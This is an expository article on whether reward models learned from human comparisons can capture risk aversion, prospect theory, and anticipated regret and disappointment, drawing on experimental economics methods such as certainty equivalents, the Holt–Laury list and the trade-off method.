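# How AI reward models represent human risk preferences and anticipated emotions

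## Reward models, risk and anticipated emotion: the basic concepts

A reward model is a function that gives a numerical score to an outcome or a stretch of behaviour. Developers fit the function to people's judgements, usually of the form "this one is better than that one", rather than writing it by hand. They then train an AI system to behave in ways that score highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and developers have used it on simulated robots, video games and, most widely, language models.

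A reward model's score stands in for what people want, which depends on more than the average result. Many people prefer a sure sum to a gamble with a higher average payoff, and many turn down an option because they expect to regret it. Economists and psychologists developed formulas for these tendencies before reward models existed, and for other purposes. Whether a learned score can represent the same tendencies depends on how developers fit the score and how they use it.

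### From a comparison to a reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in steps. At each step the agent is in some state (such as a robot's position or what a game screen shows), takes an action, and moves to a new state, often partly by chance. A policy is the rule, possibly a random one, that picks the action in each state. The agent receives a reward at every step. The return is the sum of rewards from a given step onwards, usually with later rewards counting for less. At a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps away adds 8.1 to the return. Because chance makes the return uncertain, standard training raises the expected return, which is the average over everything that might happen. The value of a state is the expected return of an agent that starts there and follows a given policy. In *Reinforcement Learning Beyond Expectation*, Ramasubramanian, Niu and colleagues (2021)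 use the same scheme with costs in place of rewards, and call an agent that optimises the plain expectation risk-neutral.

For many tasks nobody knows how to write the reward down. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, got around this by showing people pairs of video clips of the agent at work, each one to two seconds long, and asking which clip they preferred. Such a clip is a segment, and the sum of the rewards inside it is its partial return. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the partial returns of two segments under the current guess at the reward function, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is

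$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)}}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. Chess ratings work similarly, using the gap in Elo points between two players to predict how often the stronger one wins. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the formula by assuming that each item has a hidden strength and that people's choices reflect those strengths with some noise.

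Developers fit the reward function by minimising a cross-entropy loss. Each comparison adds the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the person's answer. If the model scores the first clip one point higher than the second, the comparison adds 0.31 to the loss when the person agrees and 1.31 when the person disagrees. An optimiser adjusts the function's parameters until the total loss stops falling. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which capped predicted probabilities at 95%. They normalised the rewards to average zero, since adding the same constant to every step's reward does not change predictions about clips of equal length.

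Meanwhile a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the policy to raise the sum of predicted rewards. For language models the segment becomes a whole response to a prompt. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, give the usual objective, which is to choose the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}},$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and the second term is a penalty that grows as the model's responses drift away from those of the model it started as. The recipe has lasted. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) still takes the 2017 formula and loss as the standard framework, though *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* is careful to describe the Bradley–Terry form as a useful approximation of human preferences.

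For questions of risk, it matters that this pipeline accounts for chance only after people have judged the clips. The judges see something that has already happened. The training procedure then averages the fitted score over what might happen, weighting each possibility by how often it occurs, without anyone asking the judges whether they would average that way.

### Expected utility and risk aversion

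Economists call a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities a lottery. In expected utility theory, each outcome has a utility, a number for how good it is, and the value of a lottery is the sum of those utilities, each multiplied by the probability of its outcome. A person's attitude to risk then depends entirely on the shape of their utility function.

A lottery with an even chance of paying 0 or 100 pays 50 on average. If a person's utility is the square root of the money they receive, the two outcomes have utilities of 0 and 10, so the lottery's expected utility is 5. A sure payment of 25 also has a utility of 5, so the person is indifferent between it and the lottery, and 25 is the lottery's certainty equivalent. The difference between 50 and 25 is how much average payoff this person would give up to avoid the risk.

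Grimani, Yemiscigil and colleagues (2024), in *How do emotions respond to outcome values and influence choice?*, use a general version of this calculation. With utility $u(x)=x^{\gamma}$, a chance $p$ of winning $x$ has a certainty equivalent of $x\,p^{1/\gamma}$. An exponent of 0.5 gives the 25 above, 0.8 gives about 42, and 0.35 gives about 14. At an exponent of 1, the certainty equivalent equals the average and the person is risk-neutral; above 1, the person seeks risk. Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, credit eighteenth-century decision theorists with the idea that utility rises more slowly as money grows.

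A learned score can represent this kind of risk aversion without any change to the pipeline. If the score is the square root of money, a policy that maximises the expected score takes a sure 30 (score 5.5) over the gamble (expected score 5). The same training produces a policy that gambles if the score is the money itself.

### Cumulative prospect theory

People make choices that expected utility theory cannot explain with any utility function. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) gave 156 money managers two problems with payoffs that depended on the next day's change in the Dow Jones index. The first offered $25,000 for certain or a bet that paid $25,000 if the change was below 30 points, nothing if it was between 30 and 35, and $75,000 if it was above 35. Here 68% took the certain money. The second problem was identical except that both options paid nothing below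 30 points, and 77% took the bet. Overall, 53% of the managers switched from the certain money to the bet. But the second problem removed the same $25,000 from both options in the same event, so under expected utility theory nobody has a reason to switch, whatever utilities they assign to the payoffs.

Cumulative prospect theory, the model Tversky and Kahneman proposed in response, has two parts. One is a value function, which applies to gains and losses measured from a reference point instead of to total wealth:

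$$v(x)=\begin{cases}x^{0.88} & x\ge 0\\ -2.25\,(-x)^{0.88} & x<0.\end{cases}$$

The exponent 0.88 makes each further dollar matter a little less than the one before, and the factor 2.25 represents loss aversion by making a loss weigh 2.25 times as much as an equal gain. A gain of $100 has a value of 57.5 and a loss of $100 a value of −129.5. The reference point determines whether an outcome counts as a gain or a loss. For an employee who expected no bonus, receiving $100 has a value of 57.5, while for a colleague who was counting on $200, the same $100 has a value of −129.5.

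The other part is a function that replaces probabilities with decision weights:

$$w(p)=\frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma}+(1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}},$$

with $\gamma$ at 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. For gains, a 10% chance gets a weight of about 0.19 and a 90% chance a weight of about 0.71. The word "cumulative" refers to how these weights attach to outcomes. The weight of a gain is $w$ of the chance of doing at least that well, minus $w$ of the chance of doing strictly better. On a die that pays $2, $4 or $6 on the even faces and costs money on the odd ones, the $6 prize gets a weight of 0.24 and the $4 prize only 0.10, although each comes up one time in six. It is mostly the extreme outcomes that people overweight.

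Together, the two parts give a certainty equivalent of about 37 for the even chance of 0 or 100, close to the median answer of 36 in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment. For a 10% chance of $50, worth $5 on average, the formula gives about $7.40 and the median answer was $9, so the same people who avoid an even gamble will pay more than the average payoff for an unlikely win. The pattern reverses for losses: people gamble to escape a likely loss and pay to avoid an unlikely one. Of the 25 participants, 22 showed all four tendencies.

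The parameter estimates are less reliable than the shapes of the curves. Each estimate is a median taken separately across 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, and together the medians do not describe a typical person. They imply that someone would need a possible win of about $274 to accept an even chance of losing $100, but the median participant asked for $202. Tversky and Kahneman put more weight on their qualitative findings than on the estimates. They also found almost no correlation between a person's caution about gains and their caution about losses, and concluded that there is no general trait of risk aversion. Yechiam, and Gal and Rucker, have raised objections to loss aversion. Collins reviews these in *Kahneman and Tversky’s “debatable” loss aversion assumption* but does not accept the strongest of them.

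### Feelings now and feelings later

In both theories, a person calculates a number from outcomes and probabilities. Emotion can be part of that calculation or affect the choice directly. *Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) distinguishes these two routes by when the feeling occurs.

Anticipated emotions are feelings that people expect to have once they know the outcome, such as regret, disappointment or relief. People can forecast such a feeling without feeling much while they decide. A theorist can treat the expected feeling as another consequence, alongside the money, by adding it to the utility of each outcome and weighting the total by probability as before.

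Anticipatory emotions are the fear, dread or hope that people feel while making a choice because the future is uncertain. To measure them, Grimani and colleagues asked people in a questionnaire, "How do you feel right now about choosing the gamble?" To measure anticipated emotions, they asked how people would feel after choosing the gamble and getting nothing. Loewenstein and colleagues argue that anticipatory emotions respond to how close or vivid a danger is and can override a person's own estimate of the risk. For example, many people fear plane crashes that they know are very unlikely but worry little about driving to the airport.

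Economists have also modeled the second kind. Caplin and Leahy (2001), in *Psychological Expected Utility Theory and Anticipatory Feelings*, extend expected utility to people who have feelings about an outcome before they know it, and show that such people may be inconsistent over time. A patient deciding today about a risky operation next month has four weeks of dread to consider. By the morning of the operation that dread has passed, so the patient may decide differently even though the odds are the same.

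### Two meanings of regret

"Regret" also has a technical meaning in machine learning, which is easy to confuse with the emotional one because both compare what an agent did with something better. Anticipated regret is the emotion a person expects to feel if a rejected option turns out better. Shortfall regret, the machine learning sense, is the amount by which an action's expected return falls below the best available, and it involves no emotion.

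A choice between two roads, adapted from an example in Ramasubramanian and colleagues, shows how they differ. Suppose that the motorway takes 20 minutes on nine days out of ten and 60 minutes on the tenth, when there is a jam, for an average of 24 minutes. The back road always takes 26. A driver who takes the motorway and hits the jam arrives 34 minutes later than by the back road and may feel bitter regret, but the shortfall regret is zero because the motorway was the better choice on average. A driver who takes the back road has a shortfall regret of two minutes every day, even on the day of the jam, when the driver feels only relief. A cautious driver may dread the jam enough to always take the back road.

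Regret theory in economics, which Loomes and Sugden proposed in 1982, is about the emotion of regret. Machine-learning researchers who suggest that people compare segments by regret instead of by partial return use "regret" to mean the shortfall.

### What a single score would have to carry

A curved utility function fits most easily into a reward model because it is itself a score for outcomes. But comparisons of finished outcomes provide little information about the curve. If utility is the square root of money, the utility of 25 is halfway between those of 0 and 100. A Bradley–Terry fit will put it there only if people choose 25 over 0 as often as they choose 100 over 25. Nearly everyone makes both choices every time, so these choices barely constrain the spacing. The fit spaces scores by how consistently people choose, which may not match the spacing that governs their choices between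 gambles. Adding rewards over steps creates another problem. If each step's reward is the square root of that step's money, two payments of 50 score 14.1 and one payment of 100 scores 10, though a person who cares only about the total would value them equally.

Probability weighting is harder to represent. Training averages the scores using the true probabilities, and under that averaging no set of scores for the three payoffs can reproduce the money managers' choices. A model could reproduce them only if it scored whole lotteries or if developers changed the averaging. A model can represent loss aversion only if its inputs include the reference point, because the same $100 is a gain to one employee and a loss to another. For anticipated regret, the inputs must include the option the person turned down, and for dread, the odds before the outcome was known. A two-second clip of what happened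 includes none of this information unless someone adds it.

Which of these things a single learned score can represent depends on what people were comparing and what information the score was computed from.

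## Measuring risk attitudes with choices between gambles

A task with a single decision can show what comparisons of finished outcomes leave out. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes one in which the safe action gives a reward of 0 and the risky action gives either −10 or a positive reward, $r_{\text{win}}$, with equal probability. The risky action is better if $r_{\text{win}}$ is 11, because its average reward is then 0.5, but worse if $r_{\text{win}}$ is 9, because the average is then −0.5.

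Suppose a person compares clips of the three possible endings and never makes a mistake. They prefer winning to playing safe, and playing safe to losing, whether the win is worth 9 or 11. A reward function with either number fits every answer, so an agent trained on the answers may gamble when it should not, and more comparisons of the same kind would never reveal the error. Knox and colleagues treat this as a failure of identifiability. A reward function is identifiable from a given kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would determine it, apart from differences that do not affect the best behaviour.

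### Ordinal and cardinal utility

The perfect judge's answers provide only an ordinal utility function, which ranks outcomes. In the safe-or-gamble task, the numbers −10, 0 and 9 express the same ranking as −10, 0 and 11, or 1, 2 and 3. A cardinal utility function also fixes the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes, although its zero and unit are arbitrary, like those of a temperature scale. In this task, the gap between winning and playing safe is either 0.9 or 1.1 times the gap between playing safe and losing, and the best action depends on whether that ratio is above or below 1.

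Choices between gambles can reveal the ratio. If the chance of winning is $p$, the two actions are equally good when $p\,r_{\text{win}} = 10(1-p)$. Someone who values the win at 11 gambles if the chance of winning is above about 48%, while someone who values it at 9 gambles only if it is above about 53%. We can therefore tell these two people apart by asking each whether they would gamble at a 50% chance. We could not do so by asking them to compare finished clips, even with unlimited comparisons and no errors.

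Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove how far this method reaches in tasks with many steps. They imagine a person who ranks every possible lottery over complete runs of behaviour by its expected return. Unlimited data from this person would determine the reward function except for three kinds of change:

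- Someone could multiply all the rewards by the same positive number.
- Someone could add a bonus for each state the agent enters and subtract a matching one for each state it leaves. Over a whole run these cancel, apart from an amount for the starting state that is the same for every run.
- Someone could change the rewards of moves that the agent can never reach.

None of these affects which policy is best in that environment. But Skalse and colleagues single out noiseless comparisons of outcomes as insufficient for finding the best policy when chance plays a part.

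The proof assumes that the person follows expected utility theory, with the return as the utility. The money managers who switched between the two Dow Jones problems did not follow it, and neither would anyone who weights probabilities as cumulative prospect theory describes. Such people's choices between gambles still contain information about risk that choices between finished outcomes lack, but a researcher has to separate the effect of how they value the outcomes from the effect of how they weight the probabilities.

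### Whether mistakes fill the gap

Real judges make mistakes, and under the Bradley–Terry model the frequency of those mistakes shows how far apart two scores are. This makes a noisy judge more informative than a perfect one. A person picks the worse of two clips about once in 8,100 comparisons when the scores differ by 9 points, and about once in 59,900 when they differ by 11, so anyone who could repeat the comparison often enough could tell the two versions of the task apart. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that unlimited comparisons of fragments of behaviour, with noise of exactly this form, determine the reward of every move that is possible in the environment.

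The result depends on the noise having the right form, and Skalse and colleagues point out that many other kinds of noise would not reveal spacing at all. The signal is also tiny in practice. The random answers that Christiano and colleagues allowed for produce a wrong choice in one comparison out of 20, which would hide any difference between error rates of one in 8,100 and one in 59,900.

Even with plenty of data, the consistency of people's choices is a poor guide to how much is at stake. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives the example of two pairs of chatbot responses. The worse response has an obvious spelling mistake in one pair and dangerous medical advice in the other. Nearly everyone picks the better response in both pairs, so the Bradley–Terry model gives the two improvements the same importance. Choices can also be inconsistent when the stakes are high.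 People choosing between two similar-looking mushrooms may pick almost at random, even though one is poisonous.

Whitfill and Slocum add that most preference datasets contain only one comparison of any given pair of responses, so the data don't show how often one response would be chosen over the other. This slightly overstates the problem, because a reward model pools information from similar pairs. But the pooled frequency also reflects disagreement between annotators and differences in how carefully they read.

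These frequencies also don't come from decisions about risk. Two people could make the same pattern of mistakes when comparing finished outcomes, yet one might turn down every gamble the other accepts.

Knox and colleagues favour another solution, in which people judge the decision instead of its result. If the win is worth 11, a judge who knows the odds will prefer both clips of the risky action to the safe clip, including the one in which the agent loses. If the win is worth 9, the same judge will prefer the safe clip to both. The answers differ between the two tasks even without noise, but only because the judge has already worked out which action is better on average.

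### Certainty equivalents

The simplest way economists and psychologists measure risk attitudes is to find a gamble's certainty equivalent, the sure amount a person values as much as the gamble. Tversky and Kahneman inferred it from choices instead of asking participants to name a price. A computer displayed a gamble next to seven sure amounts, and the participant chose between the gamble and each amount. The computer then displayed seven more amounts within the narrower range where the participant's choice had changed. Tversky and Kahneman estimated the certainty equivalent as the midpoint between the lowest sure amount accepted and the highest rejected.

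A certainty equivalent is easy to understand and measures a person's overall caution about one gamble, but it does not reveal where the caution comes from. For example, a power utility function with an exponent of 0.68 produces the median answer of $36 for an even chance of $0 or $100 if the person uses the true probability. A straight-line utility function produces the same answer if the person treats the 50% chance as 36%.

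More gambles help separate these explanations. If probabilities are undistorted, the median of $9 for a 10% chance of $50 requires an exponent of 1.34, which implies risk seeking. No single exponent fits both answers, so a person who gives both must be distorting the probabilities to some degree. But estimating the size of each effect requires many gambles and an assumption about the shape of both curves.

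Asking for prices causes a further problem. Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, discuss experiments by Kachelmeier and Shehata in which people demanded a high price to sell a gamble but offered a low price to buy one. People therefore seem to like risk when judged by their selling prices and dislike it when judged by their buying prices. Holt and Laury chose to use only choices, not prices.

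### The Holt–Laury price list

Holt and Laury gave each participant a list of ten choices. In every row, Option A pays $2.00 or $1.60 and Option B pays $3.85 or $0.10. Only the chance of the higher payoff changes, from 10% in the first row to 100% in the last. In the first row, Option A is worth $1.17 more on average, and only someone who loves risk would choose B. In the last row, B pays $3.85 for certain, so everyone should choose it. In between, people switch from A to B, and the row in which they switch measures their risk attitude. The experimenters then drew one row at random and played the option the participant had chosen there.

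A risk-neutral person chooses A four times, because B has the higher average from the fifth row onwards. Someone whose utility is the square root of money chooses A six times. In the sixth row, A has an expected utility of 1.35 against 1.30 for B, but in the seventh B is higher, at 1.47 against 1.37. Each number of safe choices therefore corresponds to a range of exponents. Holt and Laury ran the list with the original payoffs and again with payoffs 20 times as large, both hypothetically and for real money.

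| Safe choices | Exponent of utility | Original stakes, real money | 20 times the stakes, hypothetical | 20 times the stakes, real money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | above 1.15 | 8% | 15% | 6% |
| 4 | 0.85 to 1.15 | 26% | 29% | 13% |
| 5 | 0.59 to 0.85 | 26% | 16% | 19% |
| 6 | 0.32 to 0.59 | 23% | 25% | 23% |
| 7 | 0.03 to 0.32 | 13% | 9% | 22% |
| 8–10 | below 0.03 | 4% | 6% | 17% |

About two thirds of the participants were risk averse even when the most they could win was $3.85. With real stakes 20 times as large, and a maximum prize of $77, this rose to about four fifths. A power utility function with a single exponent cannot explain the change, because multiplying every payoff by 20 multiplies both options' expected utilities by the same factor and does not change the switching row. Holt and Laury fitted a function in which relative risk aversion grows with the stakes.

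This effect did not appear when the payoffs were hypothetical. Participants who only imagined the larger payoffs chose much as they had for the small ones, and the difference was still not significant when the imagined payoffs were 50 or 90 times the original. But in most sessions, people completed the small-stakes list first, so practice or fatigue may have contributed to the differences between lists. Holt and Laury later published new data without these order effects.

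The price list is quick to complete, and most people answer it consistently. On the first list, 28 of 212 participants switched back from B to A at least once, usually near their main switching point. But the exponents in the table are based on the assumption that people use the true probabilities. Suppose someone's utility equals the money they receive, but they weight probabilities by Tversky and Kahneman's formula. They treat the 50% chance in the fifth row as 42%, which is too low for them to prefer B, so they switch in the sixth row. Under Holt and Laury's classification, this person is slightly risk averse, with an exponent between 0.59 and 0.85, though their true exponent is 1.

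The design of the list also affects measured risk aversion. In *Measuring risk aversion with lists*, Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre found that removing some of the rows made people appear systematically less risk averse. Someone with a fixed utility function would make the same choice in each remaining row regardless of which rows were removed.

### The trade-off method

Wakker and Deneffe (1996), in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities when Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*, designed a method to measure the curvature of a utility function without knowing how people treat probabilities. Each question compares two gambles with the same odds, rather than a gamble with a sure amount.

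For example, a researcher might first offer an even chance of $100 or $9, and ask what prize would make an even chance of that prize or $0 equally good. The prize has to be enough above $100 to make up for lowering the $9 to $0. If the person answers $169, the researcher then offers an even chance of $169 or $9 and asks the same question. Suppose the person says $256.

Both increases, from $100 to $169 and from $169 to $256, compensated for exactly the same loss at the same odds. They must therefore be equally large in utility. If $w$ is the weight that the person gives to the better outcome and $x_1$ is the first answer, then

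$$w\,[u(x_1)-u(100)] = (1-w)\,[u(9)-u(0)].$$

The second answer satisfies the same equation one step further along, with the same right-hand side. The weight $w$ affects the size of the steps but not whether they are equal. In this example, $100, $169 and $256 have equally spaced square roots of 10, 13 and 16, so the answers fit a square-root utility function.

A person with the same utility function who treated the 50% chance as 42% would answer about $200 and $334. These amounts are very different from the first person's, but their square roots are 14.1 and 18.3, so the steps from 10 are again equal. The researcher would correctly conclude that both people have square-root utility. A certainty equivalent or a Holt–Laury list would have made the second person's utility function look more sharply curved than it is.

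Once the researcher has found three amounts equally spaced in utility, another question can measure how a person distorts probabilities. The researcher might ask the second person what chance of $334, with $100 otherwise, is as good as $200 for certain. Since $200 is halfway between the other two amounts in utility, the answer is the probability that this person treats as one half, which is about 65% under Tversky and Kahneman's formula. Blavatskyy credits Abdellaoui and the team of Bleichrodt and Pinto with building methods in 2000 that use the trade-off procedure to recover both the utility curve and the probability weighting curve.

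Wakker and Deneffe tried their trade-off method on money and on length of life. People were more risk averse about years of life than about money, but the method produced similar utility curves for both. Wakker and Deneffe concluded that the extra caution about life probably came from stronger departures from expected utility. An analyst who relied on certainty equivalents would have attributed that caution to people valuing each additional year less than the one before.

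Making this separation takes a few more questions than finding a certainty equivalent, and the gambles are harder to think about. Each answer also becomes part of the next question, so a careless first answer distorts all the later ones.

### How far the methods agree

If people had a stable attitude to risk, different ways of measuring it would give roughly the same result. In *The risk elicitation puzzle*, Pedroni, Frey and colleagues (2017) had 1,507 people complete six tasks for real money. Some tasks, including the Holt–Laury list, were choices between lotteries with stated odds. Others were more like games. In the balloon task, each pump earns money, but the player loses those earnings if the balloon bursts. In the Columbia card task, players turn over cards that add to their winnings and try to stop before they reach one that costs them money.

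The share of participants who looked risk seeking was 0% in the balloon task, 24% on the Holt–Laury list and 79% in the card task. Across all six measures, 13% of participants stayed on the same side of risk neutrality. Shuffling the results among participants would have produced about 9%.

People who took more risks in one task tended to take more in the others, but the correlations between the rankings were only 0.06 to 0.34. Estimates from cumulative prospect theory also varied between tasks. The median loss aversion was 1.64 with one kind of price list, 1.36 with another set of lotteries and 0.43 in the card task, meaning that the typical participant in the card task gave gains more weight than losses. Pedroni and colleagues found that neither weak numeracy nor measurement error explained much of the inconsistency. They suggest that people may construct their risk preferences while answering,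 using different strategies for different tasks.

This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to measure a user's risk attitude once and build it into an AI system. A parameter estimated from a list of lotteries may describe very little beyond how the user answers such lists. The weak correlations are compatible with a general risk tendency, but one short task would measure it poorly.

Part of the disagreement may come from how people learn the odds. People who read that an event has a 5% chance tend to give it too much weight, while people who learn the odds by watching outcomes often behave as if rare events hardly matter. Psychologists call this the description–experience gap. One reason for it is that people who watch only a few outcomes may never see the rare event. In ten draws, a 5% event fails to appear 60% of the time. Annotators who watch clips of a robot learn from experience,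 while annotators who read about a gamble learn from a description, so their answers could imply opposite attitudes to the same rare event.

Averages over many studies are steadier. In *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024) pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of about 1.96, somewhat below Tversky and Kahneman's 2.25. This supports loss aversion as a typical pattern in experiments, but it is little help in predicting how loss averse a particular user of a system will be, because estimates for the same people varied so much from task to task in Pedroni and colleagues' experiment.

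### Adding strength of preference to AI feedback

The usual training data for reward models does not include the kind of question on which these laboratory methods disagree. In a one-page conference abstract, *Evaluating the Risk Alignment of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Schweizer and Geyer-Schulz (2023) call an agent risk-aligned if it acts according to its user's attitude to risk. They tested the agent of Christiano and colleagues in simple grid worlds and identified two shortcomings. The first is the safe-or-gamble problem, in that the structure of the questions may mean that the answers contain no information about risk. The second is that the learning algorithm does not explicitly represent risk, which better questions would not fix. This second shortcoming is common. Zhao, Aguilar Escamill and colleagues (2024) observe in *RA-PbRL* that most methods for learning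 from preferences optimise the mean reward.

Whitfill and Slocum show that the missing information matters for language models even when nobody is asked about gambles. Suppose one model gives better medical advice and another writes more elegant emails. A developer who prefers the first model and a developer who prefers the second may still agree on which response to each prompt is better. Their comparisons are then identical, so any training method that uses only comparisons must choose the same model for both developers, and it will be wrong for one of them. Whitfill and Slocum use this example to prove that no such method can always find the preferred model.

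The argument has the same structure as the safe-or-gamble task. A developer does not know which prompt will arrive next, so choosing a model is like choosing a lottery in which chance picks the prompt. Whitfill and Slocum use this equivalence in their proofs, with prompts replacing uncertain states of the world. To choose well, the developer needs to know how much better one response is than another, measured on the same scale for all prompts.

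They propose to use money as the scale. Annotators state how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one. If the stated amount is $w$, training adjusts the reward function $r$ to minimise

$$\big(r(x,y')-r(x,y)-w\big)^2,$$

where $y$ and $y'$ are the worse and better responses to prompt $x$. An improvement worth $5 then counts as much as five improvements worth $1. Five annotators judged more than 25,000 pairs of responses in this way, and Whitfill and Slocum divided each annotator's amounts by their standard deviation to make them comparable. The annotators reported that stating an amount took 6–10% longer than a plain comparison. Replacing a garbled non-answer with a full explanation of data structures received a value of 6.34, whereas replacing an accurate but informal description of the nuclear family with a fuller one received 0.13.

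Whitfill and Slocum tested whether the amounts help by comparing direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, with a version that uses the stated amounts. In the most direct test, annotators compared two models that differed on only three prompts, so they could be asked which they preferred overall. Across 401 cases, the version with amounts favoured the preferred model 90% of the time, against 83% for the standard version. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the figures were 92% and 33%, with ties counted as correct for both.

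The results from full training are more modest. On new pairs, the model trained with amounts favoured the preferred response 51.6% of the time, and the model trained without them 51.1%. When Whitfill and Slocum weighted the pairs by willingness to pay, the gap widened to 56.7% against 52.8%. On differences of style, the model trained with amounts did worse, at 55.6% against 66.7%. This is roughly what one would expect from a method that shifts effort towards the cases people consider important. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares a model's responses with those of GPT-4, the win rate was 5.9% with amounts and 3.8% without, so both models lost nearly every time. A simulation showed a much larger benefit, 50% more reward, but its training labels came from the same reward model that defined success and contained no human error.

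Stated payments may not measure the utility that governs risky choices. The payments were hypothetical, and Holt and Laury found that people can treat large hypothetical sums quite differently from real ones. Whitfill and Slocum also assume that utility rises linearly with money, which risk aversion over money contradicts. In addition, every question concerns a guaranteed improvement. An annotator might pay $100 to remove a dangerous error from an answer, yet pay far more than $1 to remove a 1% chance of the same error. Whitfill and Slocum mention inferring ratings from lottery choices as future work. For example, an annotator might choose between a guaranteed mediocre answer and a coin toss between an excellent answer and a harmful one.

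## Experiments on regret and other emotions people expect to feel

Certainty equivalents, price lists and the trade-off method all assume that an outcome is worth the same to a person whatever else they could have chosen. But how people feel about an outcome often depends on the alternatives. A $50 prize is pleasant on its own but upsetting to someone who has just swapped away a ticket that won $500. In *On bad decisions and disconfirmed expectancies*, Zeelenberg, van Dijk and colleagues distinguish regret about a rejected option from disappointment, which people feel when an outcome is worse than they expected. People who foresee these feelings may choose cautiously to avoid them, and neither a utility curve nor a set of decision weights describes this reason for caution.

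### Regret theory

Loomes and Sugden's regret theory, and a similar one that Bell also published in 1982, assume that people compare two options event by event, asking in each case how much better or worse off they would be than with the other option. In the form that Bleichrodt, Cillo and Diecidue (2007) use in *A Quantitative Measurement of Regret Theory*, a person prefers option $f$ to option $g$ if

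$$\sum_j p_j\,Q\big(u(f_j)-u(g_j)\big) > 0,$$

where $p_j$ is the probability of event $j$, and $f_j$ and $g_j$ are what the two options pay if it happens. Loomes and Sugden interpret $u$ as the utility of an outcome that simply happens to a person who did not choose it. The function $Q$ adds the effect of having chosen. It is symmetric, so being 10 behind counts against an option exactly as much as being 10 ahead counts in its favour.

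If $Q$ is a straight line, the sum is just the difference between the two expected utilities, and regret changes nothing. The theory makes its own predictions when $Q$ rises more than in proportion, so that one difference of 20 outweighs two differences of 10. Take three options whose payoffs depend on which of three equally likely states occurs:

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
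| A | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| B | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| C | 20 | 0 | 10 |

Suppose utility equals money, and $Q$ squares each difference but keeps its sign. Option A pays 10 less than B in states 1 and 2 and 20 more in state 3. The signed squares are −100, −100 and +400, which average about +67, so A is preferred to B. By the same calculation, B is preferred to C and C is preferred to A.

All three options give an equal chance of 0, 10 or 20, so expected utility theory and cumulative prospect theory value them equally. No other set of scores can reproduce the preferences, because A's score would have to be above B's, B's above C's, and C's above A's. Suppose a person picks the favoured option 70% of the time in each pair. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three options the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. Its average loss is 0.69, compared with 0.61 for a model that predicts 70%, and more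 data would not close the gap.

Economists often call such cycles irrational because they expose people to a money pump. Someone holding B would pay a small fee to exchange it for A, another to exchange A for C, and a third to exchange C for B, ending up with the original option and less money. Sugden (1993), in *An axiomatic foundation for regret theory*, derives a form of the theory from axioms close to those Savage used for expected utility. The main axiom he leaves out is transitivity, which requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. With more than two options, Sugden lets the preference between any two depend on what else is available. This offers some defence against the money pump, since a person who sees all three options together faces a different choice, and the symmetry of the payoffs gives no reason to favour any of them.

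Regret theory cannot replace cumulative prospect theory because it cannot explain the choices of the money managers who switched between the two Dow Jones problems. Those problems differed only in an event in which both options paid the same amount, and under regret theory such an event should not affect the choice. Cumulative prospect theory explains the switch but cannot produce the cycle.

### Disappointment theory

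In the disappointment theory that Bell published in 1985, people compare an outcome with what they expected from the same option. For a chance $p$ of winning $x$ and otherwise $y$, the natural expectation is the average payoff. If each unit above the average adds $e$ units of elation and each unit below it costs $d$ units of disappointment, the gamble's value is

$$px+(1-p)y+(e-d)\,p(1-p)(x-y).$$

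Suppose $e$ is 0.2, $d$ is 0.6, and a gamble offers an even chance of 100 or 0. Winning is worth 110, because it beats the average by 50 and elation adds 0.2 × 50. Losing is worth −30, because it falls 50 short and disappointment subtracts 0.6 × 50. The gamble is therefore worth 40. A sure payment brings no disappointment, so this person would accept any sure amount above 40 instead of the gamble, even with a linear utility function.

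Disappointment also depends on the odds. Ending up with nothing is worth −54 to this person after a 90% chance of winning 100, but only −6 after a 10% chance. A reward model whose only input is the final payoff must give both cases the same score.

However, a model that scores whole lotteries could represent disappointment, because everything in Bell's formula comes from the lottery itself. Scoring whole lotteries is not enough to represent regret, because options A, B and C are the same lottery and differ only in how their payoffs line up, state by state, with those of the rejected option.

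### Learning what the rejected option would have paid

People have less reason to fear regretting a choice if they will never find out how the gamble they rejected turned out. Marcel Zeelenberg's team relied on this idea in the experiments reported in *Consequences of regret aversion* (1996). Participants chose between a safer and a riskier gamble that were about equally attractive, and they always expected to learn the result of the one they chose. The experimenters varied whether they would also learn the result of the other gamble.

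People were more likely to choose a gamble, whether it was the riskier or the safer one, when they knew they would see its result regardless of their choice. Regret aversion can therefore make people take either more risk or less. Neither expected utility theory nor cumulative prospect theory predicts this effect, because the extra information arrives after the choice and does not change the payoffs. Inman and Zeelenberg found the same pattern among consumers, and the effect was larger when switching to another option later was more costly.

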